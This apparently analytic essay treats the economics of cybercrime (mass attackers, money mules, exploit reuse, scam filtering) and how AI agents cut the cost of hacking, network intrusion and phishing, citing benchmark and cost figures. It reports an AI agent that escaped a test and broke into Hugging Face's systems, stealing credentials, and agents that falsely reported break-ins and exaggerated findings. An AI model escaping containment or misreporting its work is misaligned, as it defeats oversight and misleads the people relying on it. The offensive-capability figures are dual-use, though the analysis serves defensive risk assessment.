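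The threshold *T* is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. If the cost falls from $50 to $5, *T* falls to 1 in 200, and the signs need to be only 50 times more common among viable targets than among other people. Cheaper attempts therefore save the attacker money on the victims he already has, and also make it worthwhile to try people he previously could not distinguish well enough from poor targets.

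Herley had individual internet users in mind, and his argument applies much less to companies. Companies offer the concentrated, visible value that a targeted attacker needs. Their size and line of business are usually public, and the access brokers who sell to ransomware gangs can check which companies have a security hole in their network.

### Getting the money out

An attacker who has the password to a victim's bank account still can't simply send himself the money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, and a transfer to his own account would lead the police to him. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that sending money irreversibly and untraceably with only a password must be hard. American rules limit a consumer's liability for online theft to $50 if she reports it promptly, and most banks refund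 everything. If such transfers were easy, any customer could send her savings to a secret account, claim that a thief did it, and collect a refund, and banks would have gone out of business.

Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have a real job handling payments for a foreign company. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires the remaining $8,100 abroad, in person and with a signature, so the bank can't reverse it. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her $9,000 and takes $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 worse off. If the mule can't pay, the bank takes the loss.

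The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 money mules and found that most handle only one transfer. Researchers studying Torpig, a network of infected computers, counted 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. At one transfer each, emptying those accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules a year for this network alone. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule.

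If that is right, the difficulty of recruiting mules limits this kind of fraud, and stealing more passwords would not increase it. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* points out that a modest reduction in password theft would not reduce it much either. The paper's best evidence is criminals' choice of targets. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion of transactions that year. America's four largest investment firms together managed about $4.75 trillion but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. One of the four, Fidelity, asked its customers only for a username and password, so better logins don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that PayPal, unlike Fidelity, exists to send money to strangers.

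The price of stolen passwords is weaker evidence. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of the money in an account, which suggests that emptying the account is the hard part. But researchers had seen only asking prices and had not confirmed any sales, and in an earlier paper Florêncio and Herley had instead attributed the low prices to the number of cheats in these markets.

*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports a different objection from Krebs, that the main victims of stolen banking passwords were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claims to American consumers, so this objection concerns the scope of their argument. Businesses do get much of their money back. In five thefts that Krebs reported, four from businesses and one from a charity, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the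 $5 million stolen, but the remaining $1 million or so is still a good income for whoever kept it.

Criminals can also use ransomware to get paid without a money mule. Victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. Herley, writing before ransomware gangs turned to large companies, mentioned it as one option among several and thought it worked best against people without good backups. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) say the main novelty of recent years is that these gangs moved from individuals to companies and began to steal data as well, so that backups no longer solved the victim's problem. The techniques for breaking in had changed little, but the new way of collecting money made them far more profitable.

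### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Earlier research found that mass attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, although the traditional view in computer security is that somebody will eventually exploit every flaw. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes the low number to the effort involved. A work-averse attacker does not build a new exploit while the old one still gives satisfactory results. Cornish and Clarke's burglars similarly settled for a method that was good enough.

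The model concerns mass attackers, who want as many machines as possible and don't care whose. Let *N* be the number of machines they might attack and *θ* the share with a flaw that their present exploits can use. Owners install patches and antivirus updates at a rate *λ*, so after time *t* the number still open to attack is

*N · θ · e^(−λt)*

One study found that patching 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. If it takes exactly 180 days, the number of vulnerable machines halves every 54 days. An attacker who starts with 300,000 potential victims has 30,000 left after six months and 3,000 after a year.

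To reach more machines he can develop a new exploit, which has a large fixed cost. Keeping an exploit going costs little by comparison, since he mostly has to disguise the malware from antivirus programs and can automate that. So he has a reason to postpone the big payment. Allodi and colleagues calculate the best time to make it as

*T\* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · (θ′ − θ) · N ]*

provided that the expression in square brackets is at least 1. The attacker stops waiting when the gain from a little more delay has shrunk to the revenue from a single machine.

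| Symbol | Meaning | If it rises, the attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Cost of developing the new exploit | Longer |
| *r* | Revenue from each compromised machine | Less long |
| *θ* | Share of machines that the old exploits can reach | Longer |
| *θ′* | Share that the old and new exploits can reach together | Less long |
| *N* | Number of machines that might be attacked | Less long, if the new exploit reaches any new ones |
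| *λ* | Rate at which patches and other defences remove victims | Longer |
| *δ* | Rate at which the attacker discounts future income | Less long |

In the formula, faster patching (a higher *λ*) makes the attacker wait longer to replace an exploit. This is surprising, because patching reduces the old exploit's income and one would expect that to force an earlier replacement. The delay arises because Allodi and colleagues assume that the old exploit keeps earning money alongside the new one. The old exploit's income is then the same whenever the new one arrives, so only the new exploit's prospects affect the timing, and faster patching makes those worse. The formula is therefore a better guide to the effect of exploit costs than to the effect of patching.

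If a new exploit works only on machines that the attacker can already reach, *θ′* equals *θ* and the formula simplifies to *(1/δ) · log(C/r)*. Paying for a second way into the same machines is rarely worth it, so Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use one reliable exploit per version of a program. They also predict that attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will take more than 100 days to move to a new one.

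Allodi and colleagues tested this on records that the security company Symantec collected in July 2013. The records covered attacks that Symantec's software had detected on more than a million computers, going back up to three years. The software recognises an attack by its signature, a characteristic pattern, and the researchers matched 1,573 signatures to the flaws that the attacks exploited. They discarded 112 that could refer to more than one flaw. Then they checked, for pairs of attacks, whether the second used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in another version of the same program, or a different flaw in the same version.

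Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. A machine became more likely to receive an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. For browser plug-ins, the rarest kind of second attack was on a new flaw in a version that attackers could already exploit, as predicted. Office programs had no attacks on new flaws.

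Internet Explorer was an apparent exception to the model, because attackers used two different flaws in the same version. This happened with only one pair of flaws, published 98 days apart. The exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to make, and even a work-averse attacker had no reason to avoid using it.

Servers fit the model less well. Attacks on a second flaw in the same server version were about as common as attacks on a different version, though the small differences could be due to chance. Organisations maintain servers better than home computers and often put them behind firewalls, so one exploit may not be enough to get in. This matters because company servers are a common target of the more damaging attacks. Allodi and colleagues also mention chip-card criminals, who need to handle the card or terminal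 and do update their few exploits quickly.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Symantec could record only attacks that its software recognised, so the data would miss any new exploit that nobody had noticed, which probably makes attackers look less willing to write new exploits than they were. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. The data also can't rule out that the same pattern arose because few people could write exploits or because criminals had trouble finding suppliers. Above all, the records end in 2013, so they show how attackers behaved when writing an exploit took a skilled person's time.

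An older study suggests that attackers speed up when someone else does part of the work. Ransbotham and Mitra followed attempts to exploit 333 vulnerabilities in 2006 and 2007 against about 960 companies. When people published a flaw immediately instead of first telling the software's maker in private, attacks spread about 12 days sooner, though there were slightly fewer attempts in total. Attacks also spread faster when a signature for detecting them was public, perhaps because the signature helped attackers build the exploit.

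The formula predicts a shorter wait as exploits get cheaper. If the new exploit reaches no new machines, each halving of *C* shortens the wait by the same amount. At a discount rate of 1% a day, that is 69 days, whether the price falls from $100,000 to $50,000 or from $2,000 to $1,000. The wait disappears when the bracket falls to 1, which happens while the exploit still costs something, especially if it reaches many new machines. As *C/r* approaches zero, the work-averse attacker becomes the attacker of traditional security theory, who uses every flaw. If AI is having this effect, the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks should shrink, and attackers should use a larger share of known flaws and start using several flaws in the same version of a program.

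### How little skill most cybercrime needs

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a copy of a British gift voucher website and bought Google advertisements that placed it above the real one. He took the copy down after a week, having made about £6,000. The police later found the details of 12,000 credit cards on his computer, and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 in total. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton call it run-of-the-mill, since anyone can copy a website and buy an advertisement. Using many PayPal accounts was a common way to avoid attention.

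After teenagers stole customer data from the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company exaggerated the difficulty of the attack, speaking of "very smart" criminals with ever more sophisticated attacks. The teenagers had used a method older than they were, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting the most basic security measures. Nearly everybody involved in such a case gains from exaggeration. The victim looks less negligent, the attacker looks more impressive, the police have an excuse for failure or a reason to boast, and security companies sell more products. Their descriptions of an attack are therefore poor evidence of how difficult it was, and their claims that an attacker used AI call for the same caution.

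Collier and Clayton group the people involved in cybercrime by the kind of work they do. Finding a new type of attack requires great technical skill, and few criminals do it. Most discoveries come from universities, security companies and government agencies, and many never become practical methods of crime. The next level down is skilled intruders, who mostly combine known exploits, followed by people who package exploits and phishing pages into tools or rent out servers. Phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years. The tools' customers, whom Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs, cause most of the direct harm. Entrepreneurs may not know how their tools work, and their success depends on choosing a good scheme, advertising it and handling victims.

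They support this with cases and with earlier research on criminal forums, but they do not measure what share of attacks needed skill. Their account agrees with Ross Anderson's in the *Economics* chapter of *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook. He found that the patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s, even though phones had replaced laptops and companies had moved their servers to the cloud. Their account also fits the work-averse model, since most criminals get new exploits from a shared supply and do not need to invent their own.

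Some attacks overcome this inertia. In 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that was very easy to exploit, and criminals attack flaws of that kind within hours. In the formula, *C* was tiny and the number of newly reachable machines was enormous, and both shorten the wait. Rowhammer, a much-admired attack on computer memory, is difficult to use, and criminals have never used it on any scale. Collier and Clayton observe that criminals generally move into a type of crime once better tools have reduced the skill it requires.

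### Attackers who do not need a profit

The profit condition does not protect against people who want something other than money, such as revenge or vandalism. Attackers once spent several hours getting into the accounts of the journalist Matt Honan, then took over his Twitter account and wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made much money from it, but Honan still lost his data.

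Florêncio and Herley exclude these motives from their model, along with advanced persistent threats, which are patient intruders who usually work for governments. Allodi and colleagues exclude the same intruders because they make up a small fraction of attacks, though that fraction is a poor measure of their share of the harm. A spy agency's costs differ from a criminal's. The agency has already decided whose secrets it wants, so it doesn't have to search a population for viable targets. It doesn't need money mules either, because it wants the stolen documents themselves. That leaves the cost of getting in, and a government can pay a high fixed cost for a single victim. It can therefore fund attacks that would make no sense as a business, such as Stuxnet, the malware built to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

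States still have budgets, and reusing a known exploit saves them money too. Collier and Clayton say that government groups almost always work through a list of known exploits, and that they are dangerous more for their persistence than for their technique. Such a group can keep trying one organisation until somebody there forgets a patch, so the weakest-link view is about right for that organisation.

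## What AI does to the cost of breaking into software

The mass attackers whom Allodi and colleagues studied kept using old exploits because a new one took a skilled person's time. AI agents, which are AI models that run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, have recently become able to do much of that work. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that criminals already used AI widely to deceive people, but that most AI attacks on software had happened only in research settings. Since then, companies and government bodies have published what it costs to break into particular systems with an agent. Nearly all these figures count only the price of running the model.

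### The price of one success

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same task, so an agent that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. Testers usually report the share of attempts, or runs, that succeed. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, proposes a second measure, the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, then

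*cost per success = c / p*

because an attacker needs *1/p* runs on average before one works.

One of Irregular's challenges involved software that misused encryption. A leading model of late 2025 solved it in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224 on average (3.81 / 0.017). Successful runs cost only $2.87 each, because the model stops when it reaches the goal while failed runs continue until they hit a limit, but an attacker has to pay for the failures too. The amount an attacker actually spends also depends a good deal on luck. Paying for 59 runs, about $224 worth, gives a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 175 runs, which cost $667.

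The cost per success for a person is calculated the same way, as hourly pay times hours worked, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. At an assumed $100 an hour, $224 pays for a little over two hours of an expert's time. An agent that fails more than 98 times in 100 can therefore be cheaper than an expert who needs an afternoon.

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose little by failing. It is much less suitable for a government group targeting a single ministry, because a failed attempt may alert the ministry and close the way in. The measure is also undefined for a task that no run has solved. For those tasks, Irregular wants testers to publish how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is probably much harder than one abandoned after $2.

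### Known flaws at lower cost

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, evaluated three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on ten websites built for the study. Each website had a weakness like one found at a real company, such as an airline or a bank, and an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it had broken in. All three models solved the same nine challenges. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success. The other three cost roughly $3 to $7 per success, since agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs at around $2 a run.

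Fortune (2026) compared the AI's bill of under $50 with nearly $100,000 for human researchers. The human figure probably comes from bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The study lists bounties for eight of the ten original flaws, totalling $92,300, including $12,000 for the one flaw that the agents missed. But bounties are a poor measure of labour because they reflect the damage a flaw could do and have to compensate hunters for searches that found nothing, whereas the agents worked on sites that certainly had a flaw. In a fairer comparison, an expert paid $100 an hour who needed only one hour per site would still cost at least ten times as much as the agents.

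When the researchers pointed the agents at the whole domain instead of a single site, the agents found fewer of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The hidden text also helped by signalling when an agent had finished. Without such a signal, the agents reported break-ins that had not happened and exaggerated trivial findings. Nobody was defending the sites, and the costs leave out building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it.

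In the same study, Wiz's investigators asked an agent to find out how a real intruder had got into a customer's system. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing, because it never looked beyond the starting points they had given it. A human investigator widened the search and found the answer in about five minutes.

Newer models do much better on flaws that are already public. In June 2026 a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed a score of 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical known flaws in web software. At that success rate, each success costs only slightly more than a single run.

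Writing an exploit for a harder target still costs real money. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, collects the figures that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The model wrote a working exploit for a known flaw in Linux, the operating system of most servers, in about a day and for under $2,000. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits, a success rate of 72.4%, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts.

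Aleksei Volkov charged up to $1,000 for access to a company's network, so a $2,000 exploit costs more than buying access to a single company. But an attacker can reuse the exploit, and across 100 companies it costs $20 each. Speed may matter as much as price. If owners take six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines, an attacker who has an exploit the day after the flaw becomes public can still reach nearly all of them.

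### Known flaws in unskilled hands

A tool that saves an expert time may not help someone who cannot tell whether it is working. RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether AI helped people with hacking tasks and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. By contrast, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) compared newer agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes hacking abilities far more widely available "even without special expertise". The likely reason for the difference is that a person using a chatbot has to understand its advice and carry it out, while an agent carries out the steps itself.

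Money can also replace skill more directly than before. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that raising agents' budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) improved results by up to 59%. The person running the agent needed no extra knowledge.

Hacking competitions give a rough indication of how much AI helps attackers. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of teams without AI. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. AI therefore seems to help weaker competitors most, as one would expect if it makes attacks newly accessible.

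Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* covers a later contest, where the evidence seems to point the other way. Seventeen of the top 25 finishers used agents, while most of the weaker teams did not use them and did not catch up. But these results only show which teams adopted agents, so they can't tell us whether agents would have helped the others. Novice criminals may be slow to adopt agents too, although they have long bought ready-made phishing kits, and Artex is free.

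These tests measure only the technical part of the job. A novice with a good agent still has to pick a victim who will pay, collect the money and avoid arrest.

### Unknown flaws

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a flaw in one can have an exact monetary value. Researchers working with Anthropic collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and tested AI models on them. The results for thefts that happened after a model's training ended are more informative, because the model might have read about older ones during training. CyberInsider reports that the models reproduced 19 of 34 such thefts, taking $4.6 million in simulation.

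The researchers then had two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth a total of $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Subtracting that cost leaves a profit of $218, which The Decoder gives as $109 per exploit.

Choosing the targets did much to make even this small profit possible. The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts and, according to CryptoRank, kept only tokens with published code, real trades and at least $1,000 available. At $1.22 each, examining all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million. Herley's attacker struggles because he can't see which people are worth attacking, but anyone can see on a blockchain how much money a contract holds. The test also comes closer than most to including monetisation, because the exploit itself takes the money. It leaves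 out laundering, the risk of arrest and the researchers' own time, and $218 would cover little of any of them.

For ordinary software, the best-known figures again come from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. Live in the Future reports that the runs found "several dozen" flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If there were 40, they cost about $500 each. At $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay one expert for five weeks, while earlier research cited by Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that a single zero-day takes months of expert work.

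The $20 sometimes quoted as the price of finding the old OpenBSD flaw is the price of one run, and it would be the right figure only if somebody had known in advance which run would find the flaw. lucavauda also compares the campaign with the $7 million that one broker offers for a complete iPhone exploit. That comparison is uneven because the OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, while the broker wants full control of one of the best-protected products on sale. An AI that produced what the broker buys would be a better test of the gap.

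Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, which an attacker would need a second exploit to get past. Assuming the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither model succeeded against fully hardened targets.

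The absence of defenders in these tests matters least for finding flaws, because an attacker can search his own copy of the software for as long as he likes without anyone noticing. Defenders matter when he uses a flaw, and GPT-6 Astra has improved much less at that stage. It scored 52% in Irregular's tasks on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open-weight models are not far behind at finding flaws. lucavauda reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming real flaws in source code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests reasoning about how to use a flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 while the leading American models scored in the mid-seventies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

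Human experts have always found unknown flaws, but AI changes who can afford that work. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the old situation, in which a software company with 50 employees was fairly safe from expert intruders because the few experts had richer targets. If expert work costs hundreds of dollars instead of months of somebody's time, that protection weakens, even if the company's own defences have not changed.

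### Whole networks

A break-in takes more than finding one flaw, so the AI Security Institute also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent has to get in, move around and reach a final goal. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The early figures below come from the Institute, those for Kimi K3 from lucavauda, and the counts and costs for the harder network from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

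| Model | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024, now history) | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 9.8 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | First model to finish |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps on average; finished 1 run in 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Finished no run |
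| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs; median $429 and 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | All 12 runs; median $168 and 15.4 hours |

The results for GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 are for a budget of 10 million tokens. In February 2026 the Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models soon exceeded the 4.7-month trend too.

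Zero Energy is the hardest network the AI Security Institute has built. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to the Institute's post (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected it to resist attack for much longer.

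GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its observed cost per success is the cost of a run. If its true success rate were under 78%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would be below 5%, so its cost per success on this network is probably no more than about $215. At $100 an hour, the human expert's 20 hours on the much easier network would cost $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's figure is less certain because the count covers only the runs that finished, and an attacker would pay for the others too.

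The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in its setup gave the model a head start. The Institute had also chosen the target, and the agent did not have to make money from it. In a rough check outside simulations, the Institute let several leading models search a pre-release copy of its own research platform for two weeks. They found several real faults, which the staff then fixed.

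The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Zero Energy results. The post's summary says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the agency also considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, although none of its advice is new.

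The point about old risk analyses seems right even allowing for the test's favourable conditions, since an analysis from 2025 probably assumed that few attackers could break into a hardened network. The test is much weaker evidence about how many attacks will follow. By September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports no comparable rise in attacks, and the NCSC's "marked rise" dates only from that month.

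### Whether the tests understate the cost

A sceptic can fairly argue that a real attack costs more than a test, because people may be watching the network, an agent's activity is easy to notice, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which company has a flaw. lucavauda replies that failure has become cheap. At $20 an attempt, an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts doesn't need any one of them to be likely to work.

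How good this reply is depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that with probability *d* it alerts the defender, who closes the way in. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, his chance of getting into that particular network is

*p / (p + d)*

With Irregular's success rate of 1.7% and an assumed *d* of 10%, an attacker has about a 15% chance of breaking into a given target before being detected. Those are poor odds for a spy who wants one ministry's files. A criminal who will accept any company still spends *c/p*, or $224, on AI per success, because each attempt costs the same and is equally likely to work at any company. But he has to try about seven companies for each success. If finding each one costs $50, that adds about $344, more than he spends on AI. Detection therefore raises his costs mainly by making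 him find more targets, unless he also loses a valuable exploit or the police trace him.

A noisy attack does not always get caught. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and, over four and a half days, worked its way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Hugging Face's security software connected the signals correctly but rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call. The agent stole login credentials, though it was not trying to make money from them. This is one case, but it happened on a live, defended network.

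lucavauda admits that the reply has limits. An attack is a chain of steps, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step, so one more step that stops half of all attempts doubles the cost per success. If a step is impossible for a model, no number of attempts will help. lucavauda's example of such a wall is Kimi K3, which failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit, while leading models succeeded in 20 of 41. But 41 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. At $40 a run, that would mean a success for less than $600, so the wall may only be a steep price.

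Test costs can also overstate what attackers spend. Irregular notes that an attacker with better tools may spend less than the testers did. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs partly to "illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. Costs also fall quickly. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy dropped by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

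## What AI does to the cost of fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters persuade victims to send money themselves, so they often don't need to break into anything. Fraud accounted for 85% of the $20.9 billion in internet crime losses reported to the FBI for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Most of the work in fraud is writing and conversation, which language models could do before they could hack a network.

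### Where the labour goes

A scammer has to reach people, find the few who will pay, talk to them until they do, and move the money somewhere safe. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how large gangs organise this. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting, a scam in which a false friend or lover draws the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia.

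Reaching people is cheap. Workers send texts that appear to have gone to the wrong number, or write from fake social media profiles that often cost $70 to $100 to set up. One former worker said a ready-made copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. In the first conversations, the workers ask about the target's age, job, family and investing experience, and the team uses the answers to decide whether to continue. If it does, the workers message the target daily for weeks or months. Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over, shows the victim some early "profits" and presses for larger sums. Because victims pay in cryptocurrency, the gang doesn't need to recruit money mules to collect from banks, though it still has to launder the proceeds.

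In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and talked to them. If everyone cost the same, an AI that did all of that work would cut the wage bill to about an eighth. The real saving would be smaller, since forced workers cost less than the managers, launderers and programmers who would remain.

### Why the first email is so implausible

An older scam shows how the cost of talking to victims affects the rest of a fraud. An email offers a share of a hidden fortune, and the scammer soon asks anyone who replies to pay fees first. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reports that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues them mentioned Nigeria and 34% another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, and since the rest of the story is invented, the scammer could just as easily name a different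 country.

Herley argues that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The scammer loses the most on people who write back for weeks but never pay. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so those who reply are mostly very gullible. A more believable email would bring in more replies, and even more victims, but less profit.

Let *d* be the share of people who would end up paying, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation that comes to nothing. Talking to everybody pays only if

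*d > C / (G + C)*

so if 1 person in 100 would pay, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*. Otherwise the scammer must be selective. If he makes his email slightly more believable, he gains *G* for each extra person who pays and loses *C* for each extra person who doesn't. He should stop when

*Δt / Δf = ((1 − d) / d) · (C / G)*

where *Δt* is the increase in the share of paying people he talks to, and *Δf* the increase in the share of the others. The larger the right-hand side, the stricter his filter should be.

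Herley offers little direct evidence that scammers reason this way, or that they arrived at the wording by trial and error. A website that collects scam emails may contain few subtle ones, and many scammers may copy a text that has worked for someone else. But the arithmetic holds whether or not it explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria.

### What changes when AI does the talking

In the second formula, a tenfold fall in *C* loosens the best filter exactly as much as a tenfold rise in *G*. Suppose 10,000 people in a million would pay, and a scammer nets $900 from each victim and spends $100 on each failed conversation. With a filter Herley uses as an example, the scammer earns the most by talking to 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of the rest. If AI cuts the cost of a failed conversation to about $9, he earns the most by talking to 81.8% of those who would pay and 18.2%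 of the rest.

| | Failed conversation costs $100 | Failed conversation costs about $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 3,400 | 8,180 |
| Failed conversations | About 13,000 | About 180,000 |
| Profit | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The scammer wastes 14 times as many conversations but earns three times as much. At $9 per conversation, he would break even by talking to the whole million, so the filter still raises his profit but he no longer needs it to avoid a loss. He can send a believable first email. He can also target poorer victims, since a scammer who must spend $100 on each victim can't profit from someone with $80 to lose.

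Cheaper conversations also make beginners less likely to go broke before finding a victim. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. With $10,000, he can make 500 attempts and has a 60% chance of finding no victims. At $2 per attempt, he can make 5,000, and that chance falls below 1%.

The effect should be smaller for romance-baiting, which already opens with an ordinary text message. Its victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so *G* is large enough to pay for many failures even with human labour. According to the insiders, gangs leave the final stage to their most skilled people. If AI more than doubles the number of victims ready to invest, there may be too few of these specialists to handle them all.

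### Experiments with phishing

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written to target them. For some emails, GPT-4o was given only the employer's name. For the most detailed, it was also given the person's job, duties, a co-worker and a shared project. The odds that participants would say they'd click the link rose by 28% with each of the three increases in detail, so they roughly doubled overall. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. But the participants knew that every email was fake, and what people say they would click is weak evidence of what they do click.

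*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured real clicks among 7,741 employees of a German university. Open-weight models searched the web for each employee's email address, wrote a profile of the employee and composed an email tailored to that profile.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked the link | Effort per email |
|---|---|---|---|
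| AI, personalised | 3,310 | 10.0% | About $0.03 |
| AI, same for everyone | 2,165 | 3.7% | Almost none |
| Human, same for everyone | 2,166 | 4.1% | Almost none |
| Human, personalised | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes |

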